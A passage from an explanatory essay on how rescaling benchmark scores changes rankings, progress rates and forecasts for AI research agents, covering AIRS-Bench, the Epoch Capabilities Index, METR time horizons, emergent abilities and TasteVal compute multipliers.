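The rest of the ranking is more stable. If we treat differences below 0.04 (two standard errors) as noise, the 14 agents fall into four groups (of three, three, four and four agents), with gaps of at least 0.08 between neighboring groups. Changing from log-distance to Elo reverses the order of six of the 91 pairs of agents. In each of these pairs, the two agents' log-distance scores differ by at most 0.020 and both agents are in the same group, so no agent moves from one group to another.

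This is encouraging, but Elo is only one alternative, and a linear scale could still move an agent between groups. To check, an analyst would need each agent's linear mean, which Lupidi and colleagues do not report. They plot each agent's linear score on each task without printing the numbers, and the dataset they posted on the hosting site Hugging Face contains a table of tasks but no run results.

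### Does greedy search beat the alternatives?

Lupidi and colleagues print linear results only as averages for each scaffold in four bands of five tasks each. They form the bands, which run from easy to expert, by ranking the tasks by average score across all agents and runs.

| Band | Greedy, log-distance | ReAct, log-distance | Greedy, linear | ReAct, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
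| Medium | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Expert | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All tasks | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Greedy agents score higher than ReAct agents on both scales, by 35% on log-distance but only 9% on the linear scale. ReAct's only lead is 0.01, on the five expert tasks scored by log-distance. Even allowing for rounding, those tasks would need at least 16 times the weight of the others to put ReAct ahead overall, so no plausible weighting of the bands reverses the order. Each band's score is an average, though, so ReAct may still win clearly on some individual tasks.

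The linear lead of 0.04 may still be noise. The six greedy agents have about 1,200 runs in total, and the two ReAct agents have about 400. If scores on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.35, two standard errors of the difference between the groups would be 0.04. That much variation is plausible on a scale where a crash scores 0 and many valid runs score close to 1.

Greedy agents outscored ReAct agents on average, but that doesn't establish that greedy search is the better scaffold. The greedy group includes o3-mini and the two gpt-oss models, which Lupidi and colleagues did not run with ReAct. Only two models ran with both scaffolds. GPT-4o does much better with greedy search (0.309 to 0.178), but Meta's CWM does slightly better with ReAct (0.302 to 0.287). Elo ratings put the same scaffold ahead as these scores do for each model.

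The comparison between greedy and one-shot agents depends more on failed runs than on the transform. With gpt-oss-120b, the greedy agent scores 0.402 and the one-shot agent 0.161, but dividing each mean by the share of valid runs gives about 0.50 for both. These averages therefore don't show that the greedy agent's valid programs are better than the one-shot agent's.

(They don't show that the programs are equally good either. The one-shot agent's valid runs may have come mainly from the easier tasks, in which case a comparison task by task would favor the greedy agent.)

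### Distance to human results and task difficulty

Claims about distance from the human reference point are much less stable than the ranking. The average score over all agents and tasks is 0.21 on the log-distance scale and 0.33 on the linear scale. About 59% of runs were valid, so counting only those would raise the averages to roughly 0.36 and 0.56. An author could therefore write either that the average agent covers about a fifth of the distance to published results or that it covers more than half.

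Even the preferred version is uncertain, because Lupidi and colleagues give the overall average as 24.1% in their text but 0.212 (21.2%) in their chart. The 14 agents' scores and the 20 tasks' scores both average 0.212, so the lower figure is consistent with their other results. The higher figure may be an average over individual runs, which would give more weight to agents with more runs. The difference between the two figures is nearly three times the gap between the scores of the first and third agents.

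The choice of scale does not affect how often agents beat the published results. At least one run beat them on each of four tasks, and no run did on the other 16.

The order of the tasks also changes. When Lupidi and colleagues switch from log-distance to the linear scale, nine of the 20 tasks move to a different difficulty band. Web traffic forecasting goes from expert to medium because its average rises from 0.07 to 0.37. Two tasks that compare the meaning of sentences are the easiest by log-distance, with averages of 0.48. On the linear scale they drop to sixth and seventh place, even though their averages rise to 0.52, because five chemistry tasks now score higher. Anyone claiming that agents are better at language tasks than at chemistry would therefore need a reason to prefer log-distance.

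Recomputing the scores of these 20 tasks doesn't remove all the influence of the original scale, because Lupidi and colleagues used that scale to choose the tasks. They started with about 100 tasks and searched for a subset that would give each agent nearly the same mean log-distance score as the full pool, while keeping the rankings and mix of subjects similar. The best subset, found with a genetic algorithm, had an average error of 0.004 per agent.

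Choosing 20 tasks that match the full pool's average scores is a sensible way to make a benchmark cheaper to run. However, the tasks were matched on only one scale, and a search based on linear scores might have kept different ones. The average error of 0.004 is twice the gap between the top two agents, so the 20 tasks can't establish which of them would have led on the full pool. Later research builds on the same choices. *AI Research Preference Models*, for example, reports mean log-distance scores on these 20 tasks.

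### Evidence that rankings are often stable

Rankings are often more reliable than the scores they are based on. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied whether a few tasks from a benchmark could replace the full set, since running an agent on a full benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars. It used data from eight benchmarks of agents that write code, browse the web or handle customer requests. On the largest, 101 agents had attempted 89 tasks.

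Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using some agents' results, then used it to predict other agents' scores and ranks on the full benchmark. In some tests the new agents were chosen at random, and in others they used an unfamiliar scaffold or had joined the leaderboard later. Spearman's correlation between predicted and actual ranks stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, but the score predictions were much less reliable. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.54 in the hardest. On one web-browsing benchmark R² was negative, meaning the predictions were less accurate than assigning every agent the average score, while the rank correlation remained above 0.90.

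These figures come from whichever method of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlations were between 0.85 and 0.91. Ndzomga recommends keeping tasks that are solved in 30% to 70% of attempts, because tasks that almost every agent fails are little help in telling which agent is better.

The study varied the tasks, the scaffolds and the dates, but not the transform or the anchors. Varying the transform would have made little or no difference, because almost all of the tasks are pass or fail. On such a task, an increasing transform can only change the two numbers that stand for failure and success, and min-max normalization maps them back to 0 and 1. Most AI research benchmarks use metrics with many possible values, where the transform can change how large one lead between agents is relative to another.

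Ndzomga also argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores because "affine distortions to the score scale leave orderings intact". An affine change multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so it can't change the order of the final averages. The argument doesn't cover taking logarithms of each task's errors or giving each task a different unit before averaging, because neither change is affine in this sense.

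A high correlation can also hide the reversals that people care about most. Across the 14 agents in AIRS-Bench, the rankings by log-distance and by Elo have a Spearman correlation of 0.96, at the top of Ndzomga's range, yet they put different agents first. The correlation is high because some of the agents are so far apart that almost any measure will put them in the right order.

Huang and colleagues come closer to the test described here, because they changed the scoring formula itself. DRBench Pro scores breadth (how many major directions of a topic a report covers) and depth (how far it follows each one) separately. Four parameters control how judgments about individual facts add up to these scores. Huang and colleagues raised and lowered each parameter in turn and checked whether the order within each of the 120 pairs of agents reversed. They call a reversal practical if the two agents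 differ by more than half a percentage point both before and after the change.

The eight variations produced three practical reversals in depth and none in breadth. All three came from changing the parameter that sets how much credit a report gets for a fact itself rather than for the more detailed facts that follow from it. Counting reversals of any size, each variation reversed at most six pairs.

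The half-point threshold is a convention rather than an estimate of noise. Each agent's score is an average over 144 research questions. If the difference between two agents' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.8 points, so even some practical reversals could be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues changed one parameter at a time and kept the larger choices fixed, including the use of a geometric mean to combine breadth and depth into the headline score. Replacing it with an arithmetic mean of the published averages reverses only one pair, GPT-5.6 Sol and one version of Qwen3.8 Max, which are within 0.2 points of each other under either mean. Ranking the agents by breadth instead of depth reverses far more pairs, 26 of 120, and 21 of those reversals meet the definition of practical. Perplexity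 Sonar Deep Research, for example, is third in depth and eleventh in breadth.

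## Testing claims about the speed of progress

A ranking compares agents at one point in time. A claim about progress compares results from different dates, and people make four such claims, often from the same chart:

- Scores rose.
- Scores rose by a certain amount.
- The rise is speeding up or slowing down.
- Scores will reach a certain level by a certain date.

These claims depend on the choice of scale to very different degrees.

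### Three results on one task

Suppose the best agent's accuracy on a task is 0.50 in the first year, 0.80 in the second and 0.95 in the third, with the same test questions, time limit and hardware throughout. The table shows the yearly gains in accuracy and in log-distance, the negative logarithm of the error rate.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
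| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Log-distance | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second gain is half the first when measured in accuracy, but one and a half times the first when measured in log-distance. Normalizing the scores with a floor and a reference point doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it divides both gains by the same number.

Other scales can produce any positive ratio of the second gain to the first. For any positive number r, a scale can assign 0 to the first result, 1 to the second and 1 + r to the third. This scale is increasing, and it makes the second gain r times the first. Unless someone justifies a particular scale, three results on one task therefore show that scores rose, but not by how much or whether the rise sped up.

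A forecast that accuracy will reach 0.99 by a certain date has the same outcome on any scale that preserves the order of scores. But the reasoning behind the forecast depends on the scale. Repeating the agent's latest gain in accuracy would bring it to an impossible 1.10 next year, while repeating its latest gain in log-distance would bring it to about 0.988.

Comparisons of elapsed time are more robust to the choice of normalization. If one company's agents took two years to get from 0.50 to 0.80 and another's took one, the second company covered that range twice as fast, and this remains true under any increasing transform of the scores.

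When each score is an average over several runs, even the claim that scores rose can depend on the scale. The claim holds on every increasing scale only if, at every score threshold, the share of the newer agent's runs that reach the threshold is at least as large as the older agent's share.

### From 23% to 46%

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

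One can describe the first change as a doubling of successes or as a 30% fall in failures. To extrapolate it, someone has to decide which quantity will keep changing at the same rate. If f is the transform that makes the trend straight, the time from October until the agents reach 95% is

months = 7 × (f(0.95) − f(0.46)) / (f(0.46) − f(0.23))

The next table applies this formula to both groups of tasks. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

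| Quantity that changes at a constant rate | Change, 2–4 hours | Change, 4–8 hours | Months to 95%, 2–4 hours | Months to 95%, 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, as a ratio | × 2.0 | × 2.7 | 7 | 7 |
| Success rate, in percentage points | +23 | +22 | 15 | 19 |
| Log-odds of success | +1.05 | +1.28 | 21 | 19 |
| Failure rate, as a ratio | × 0.70 | × 0.75 | 47 | 62 |

For the shorter tasks, the date ranges from May 2027 to September 2030. This range is an illustration, not a forecast, because it is based on only two observations, and all four curves fit both exactly.

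Whether the shorter or longer tasks in the table saw faster progress also depends on the measure. The shorter tasks improved more in percentage points and in the reduction of failures, while the longer tasks improved more in the ratio of successes and in log-odds.

Constant doubling would take the success rate past 100% in eight months, and linear growth would do so in about 16, so both trends must slow before then. Constant growth in the success rate or in its log-odds would also bring agents to 95% on the longer tasks slightly before the shorter ones, which is odd if longer tasks are harder. A constant proportional fall in failures avoids both problems but could still be wrong.

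More data would help only partly. For May 2027, the four methods predict success rates on the shorter tasks of 92%, 69%, 71% and 62%, in the order of the table. A result near 70% would rule out constant doubling, but it would not distinguish a straight line from a steady rise in log-odds, even though the dates they predict for reaching 95% are six months apart.

This comparison assumes that March's tasks resemble October's. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI updated its method for the comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures therefore don't isolate a change in capability.

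A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if agents improved at neither.

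The mix of tasks can also hide progress, because people give agents harder work as the agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's coding tool Codex at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes part of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty.

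OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the mix of tasks by giving March's tasks to October's agents, or by weighting each kind of task by its share in March. It would also need to hold spending fixed. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, grew by 62% between September and October alone, so agents may have had more computation available for each task.

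### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks can track progress for only a short time, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index rates language models in general rather than research agents, but OpenAI includes its own version, the "OpenAI ECI", among the measures of research output in its report.

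Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 published scores of 179 models. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, provided that enough other models link them.

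The formula uses only α(C − D), so its result stays the same if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fix the scale's zero and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Methodology* stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

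These conventions are harmless because, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, they never change the ratio of two gains. If the model is right, equal steps also multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers on any one benchmark by the same factor. The leading models gained about 0.55 of the original units a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, that gain multiplies the ratio by nine, so scores in successive years might be 10%, 50%, 90% and 98.8%.

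The steps are equal only because of the assumed curve. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the first three scores would still be a year's progress apart, but the rise from 90% to 98.8% would take only 22% of a year. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line of this kind to the real data, it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve, so goodness of fit gives little reason to prefer either.

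Overlapping benchmarks reduce the disagreement, because a model near the top of an easy benchmark is often in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves are similar. But the overlap doesn't remove a more basic difficulty, which psychologists had already encountered when they used almost the same formula to test people.

Frederic Lord, who invented the story about football numbers, discussed it in *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems* (1980). He argued that the ability scale on which these curves take their standard shape has no special claim to be the correct one. To see why, replace every capability C by C′ = e^C and every difficulty D by D′ = e^D. The formula becomes

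score = C′^α / (C′^α + D′^α)

This version predicts the same scores as the original for every model on every benchmark, so no amount of benchmark data can distinguish the two scales. But a capability that rises by equal amounts on the original scale rises by equal percentages on the new one, so steady progress becomes accelerating progress.

The original scale does keep the model simple, because the benchmarks' curves on it differ only in position and steepness. That is a good reason to use it for predicting scores, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the scale require the same research effort or have the same value. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a 10-point jump as in theory equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in the index.

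### Has the index's growth sped up?

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break, and used a computer to find the date of the break. The leading models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the doubling they set as the threshold for detection. When they included sparser data from before 2023, the later rate was about 1.7 times the earlier one.

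A later analysis by Epoch AI similarly found that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year on the public index. Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 but urges caution about estimates from before 2023, which are part of the slower period.

A search for the best break will often find one by chance. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, a detection would raise the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only 72%, even if the method caught every real one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend combining the method with other evidence.

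Whether progress accelerated also depends on the scale. At 8 points a year for two years and 15 for the next two, the best score rises by 16 points and then by 30. But progress is steady if we measure it by the logarithm of the score's distance from a zero set 18.3 points below the starting level. That distance grows from 18.3 to 34.3 and then to 64.3, multiplying by 1.87 each time. On this scale, a point at the end of the four years counts for 28% as much as a point at the start. That is a large difference, but we can't rule it out from the benchmark scores.

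The most defensible claim is therefore that the log-odds of benchmark success began to grow faster. This does not establish whether research ability also began to improve faster.

Comparing several metrics makes a claim of acceleration less dependent on one set of benchmarks. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a report by Epoch AI, uses four metrics, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The report takes the logarithm so that past progress is roughly linear, because steady exponential growth would always look like acceleration in plain hours. On the logarithmic scale, acceleration means that doublings became more frequent. That is a sensible definition, but it treats acceleration as a departure from an earlier trend on a scale chosen to make that trend straight.

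Tech Jack Solutions writes in its summary of the report that three of the four metrics show non-linear growth and that capabilities are increasing faster over time. But a trend that changes pace only once is also non-linear. Epoch AI describes the index's frontier as rising linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without built-in reasoning. This fits a speed-up in 2024 followed by steady growth, not continuing acceleration.

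Comparisons over a few months are too noisy to settle the question. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, its o1 scored 142.7 in December, and its o3 scored 147.1 the following April. These scores imply a rate of 23 points a year, then 13. However, the 90% interval for o1 extends down to 140.9. With that value the rates would be 16 and 19, so the apparent slowdown would become a speed-up. (In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.)

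Converting the index to another scale can make a modest trend look dramatic. Ho and colleagues found that a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from the index with those that OpenAI measured on its own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long. This gap shows the danger of applying the index's trend to a different quantity. It does not refute the index, because tasks inside a company are messier than benchmark tasks.

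### Test scores and happiness

Economists found the same weakness in studies of schoolchildren. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) examined reading scores from two large American surveys. On the published scales, the gap between Black and white children grew in the first years of school. Rescaling the scores in plausible ways that preserved their order reversed that growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

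Whether agents appear to be catching up with researchers can also depend on the scale. Suppose the best agent's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 in a year while the best published result rises from 0.80 to 0.92. The gap in accuracy narrows from 20 percentage points to 12. But the agent made twice as many errors as the published method at the start and makes two and a half times as many at the end, so the gap widens on a log-distance scale. On either scale, the agent now matches the best published result from a year earlier.

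In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Bond and Lang extended the argument to surveys in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers commonly assume that these answers reflect an underlying level of happiness with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and then compare the averages of two groups. If the underlying level x has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(cx) is

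e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The spread σ now affects the average. If c is large enough, a group with a lower original mean but a larger spread has the higher transformed average. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, a transform that curves the other way reverses the order. So unless the spreads are exactly equal, each group ranks first under some increasing transform. Bond and Lang used this method to reverse prominent findings in nine areas of happiness research.

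Rescaling scores can make an improvement between two generations of agents look like a decline. Suppose an older agent's scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a newer agent's average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both sets are normally distributed, applying the transform e^(2x) to each score gives the older agent an average of 3.25 and the newer one 3.06.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that a reversal is often impossible or requires people to use the answer scale very unevenly. They argued from earlier studies that people use such scales in a roughly linear way, and found that few results in a large German survey were at risk of reversal. This is a good reply for happiness surveys, where researchers can study how people choose their answers.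 Applying it to benchmarks would require comparable evidence about how raw scores relate to research ability. Without that evidence, an analyst can still report how uneven a scale would have to be for the trend to reverse.

### Sudden jumps in ability

An earlier dispute about language models depended on a transform that many readers did not notice. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic and other tasks, accuracy stayed near zero or chance as models grew, then rose sharply. These jumps seemed to mean that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

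Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement on each digit looks like a late jump on the whole answer.

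When Schaeffer and colleagues used a metric that gave partial credit, arithmetic performance improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the performance of image models appear to jump by choosing a suitably strict metric.

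Wei replied that a strict metric is often the right one, since a wrong sum is of little use even if most of its digits are correct. This is a fair defense of the metric, but it does not show that the model itself changed abruptly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) gave stronger evidence for real thresholds. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even with metrics that give partial credit. The choice of metric therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them.

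The same arithmetic applies to long research tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. If the success rate on each step rises from 97.1% to 98.5%, which cuts the failure rate about in half, the success rate on the whole task rises from 23% to 46%.

### One agent's generations on four benchmarks

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* compares successive versions of an agent whose code another agent repeatedly rewrote. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept only those that raised the average score on a set of test tasks. It kept seven, and the best average rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years.

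A chart of the best score so far can never go down, even if every rewrite is useless. If the average scores of a hundred equally good agents vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of them will on average appear about 0.025 better than a typical one. The researchers therefore tested the original agent, version 47 and version 85 (the final one) on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The table gives the results with standard errors.

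| Agent | ALE-Bench (rating) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0–1) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | FML-bench (improvement, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

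Both later versions beat the original on all four benchmarks, so the claim that the agent improved does not depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Version 85 also has a higher average than the human-built agent in every column, although its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-bench are small enough to be due to chance.

Progress between versions 47 and 85 is much less clear. Version 85 is ahead on ALE-Bench and FML-bench, and version 47 is ahead on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. Only the ALE-Bench difference clearly exceeds the noise. If scores are rescaled so that the original agent gets 0 and version 47 gets 1 on each benchmark, version 85 averages 1.08 with ALE-Bench and 0.96 without it. The conclusion that the later rewrites helped in general therefore depends on one benchmark out of four.

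The evidence that progress slowed is stronger. On three benchmarks, scores improved over the first 47 steps and did not measurably change over the next 38. On ALE-Bench, the rating rose by 177 points and then by 77 over the same two periods. The later steps contributed more per step there only if a point above 1,713, the rating after step 47, is worth almost twice as much as a point below it.

Normalizing to the human-built agent would have reversed the ranking on ALE-Bench, where that agent scored below the original. With the original as the floor and the human-built agent as the reference point, version 85, the better agent, would score about −10 and version 47 about −7. The separate columns avoid this problem, but the selection of rewrites relied on an average over different kinds of task. Several rejected rewrites fell short of the best agent by only 0.004 to 0.007, which is within the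 noise. If the tasks had been scaled differently, some of these rewrites might have been accepted, and later versions would then have descended from different code.

The researchers also tested directly whether self-improvement speeds itself up. They had version 47 rewrite a copy of itself and compared it with the human-built agent doing the same job. Each made three runs of 50 steps. Version 47's average score approached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent's after about 40, but the two finished at nearly the same score, 0.780 and 0.782. The number of steps needed to reach a given score is a good measure here because it doesn't depend on how the score is scaled. But the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent made only three runs.

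## Converting scores into time, compute or money

Counting the steps an agent needs to reach a given score avoids choosing a scale for the score. Researchers apply the same idea to human hours, computation and money. They report how many hours, GPU-hours or dollars a person or another agent would need to match an agent's result, rather than reporting that the agent scored 0.80. Hours, GPU-hours and dollars are ratio scales with the same unit on every task, so it makes sense to say that one result took twice as much of a resource as another.

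### Comparing costs at equal results

Let s(c) be the best score someone has reached after spending an amount c of the resource. The cost of a target score s* is the smallest c for which

s(c) ≥ s*

Applying an increasing transform f to the scores doesn't change the amount of time, compute or money, c, needed to reach the target score s*, because f(s(c)) ≥ f(s*) holds for exactly the same values of c as s(c) ≥ s*. If a reference run needs 40 GPU-hours to reach the target and an agent needs 20, the agent's compute-equivalent gain is 40/20, or 2, and calculating it doesn't require a floor score. The gain is the same whether the task reports accuracy, error rate or the logarithm of either.

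METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study of time-equivalent gain. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. On Google's similar task, one result was 23%, 60% or 100% better than the human solution, depending on the formula. Comparing the hours any two runs took to reach the same script running time avoids choosing a formula, but averaging several people's running times first would require that choice again.

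### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses what an agent can do as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours.
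2. The agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With t for the task length and h for the horizon, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is 1/2. If β is 0.6, it is about 60% on tasks half as long as the horizon and 40% on tasks twice as long. Only the ratio t/h matters, so going from one hour to two makes a task harder by as much as going from eight hours to sixteen.

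A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length is near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

One of the method's developers, writing for METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor an agent can replace. It is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

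In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours at the time, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year. The same models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgment, so the work-week horizon does not apply to every kind of task.

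### Changing the success level, the curve or the tasks

Solving the formula for the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p gives

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The table extends the same curve to higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Opus 4.6's horizon |
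|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

METR reports only the 50% and 80% levels because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks. The last rows of the table are therefore not credible measurements, but they show how much the claim that a model "can do twelve-hour tasks" depends on accepting failure half the time.

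The curve itself is also uncertain. In an analysis of its own modeling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. A model can therefore do better on some tasks and no worse on any, yet have a shorter time horizon, whereas an average of normalized scores can't fall when results improve in this way.

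Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives every model the same β. With that curve, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 8.4 hours, according to METR's figures.

The choice of tasks can affect a time horizon as much as the choice of curve. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7.2 hours. The drop came almost entirely from removing RE-Bench, whose research tasks are all public and unusually well suited to Opus 4.6. An earlier revision of the task set (METR, 2026) lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. With the revised tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about tenfold to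 about 17-fold per year.

### TasteVal's compute multiplier

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) convert scores into compute instead. They measure the part of research ability they call experimental taste, which is the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models.

To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each run has a budget of 40 hours of computation on one H100 GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. The experts could not use AI to design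 experiments or interpret the results. The best expert attempt on each task is the reference.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the weaker run's whole budget, but only the GPU-hours the stronger run needed to reach that score. The model's compute multiplier is the expert's GPU-hours divided by the model's. If each has a budget of 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert instead reaches the model's final score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

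They run most models six times per task and take the geometric mean of the multipliers, first within each task and then over tasks. As with the computers Fleming and Wallace compared, the result is consistent whichever side is the reference, but it does not give the total saving. Suppose an expert needs 40 GPU-hours on one task and 20 on another, and a model needs 10 and 40. The multipliers are 4 and 0.5, with a geometric mean of 1.41. Completing both tasks would take the expert 60 GPU-hours and the model 50, a ratio of only 1.2.

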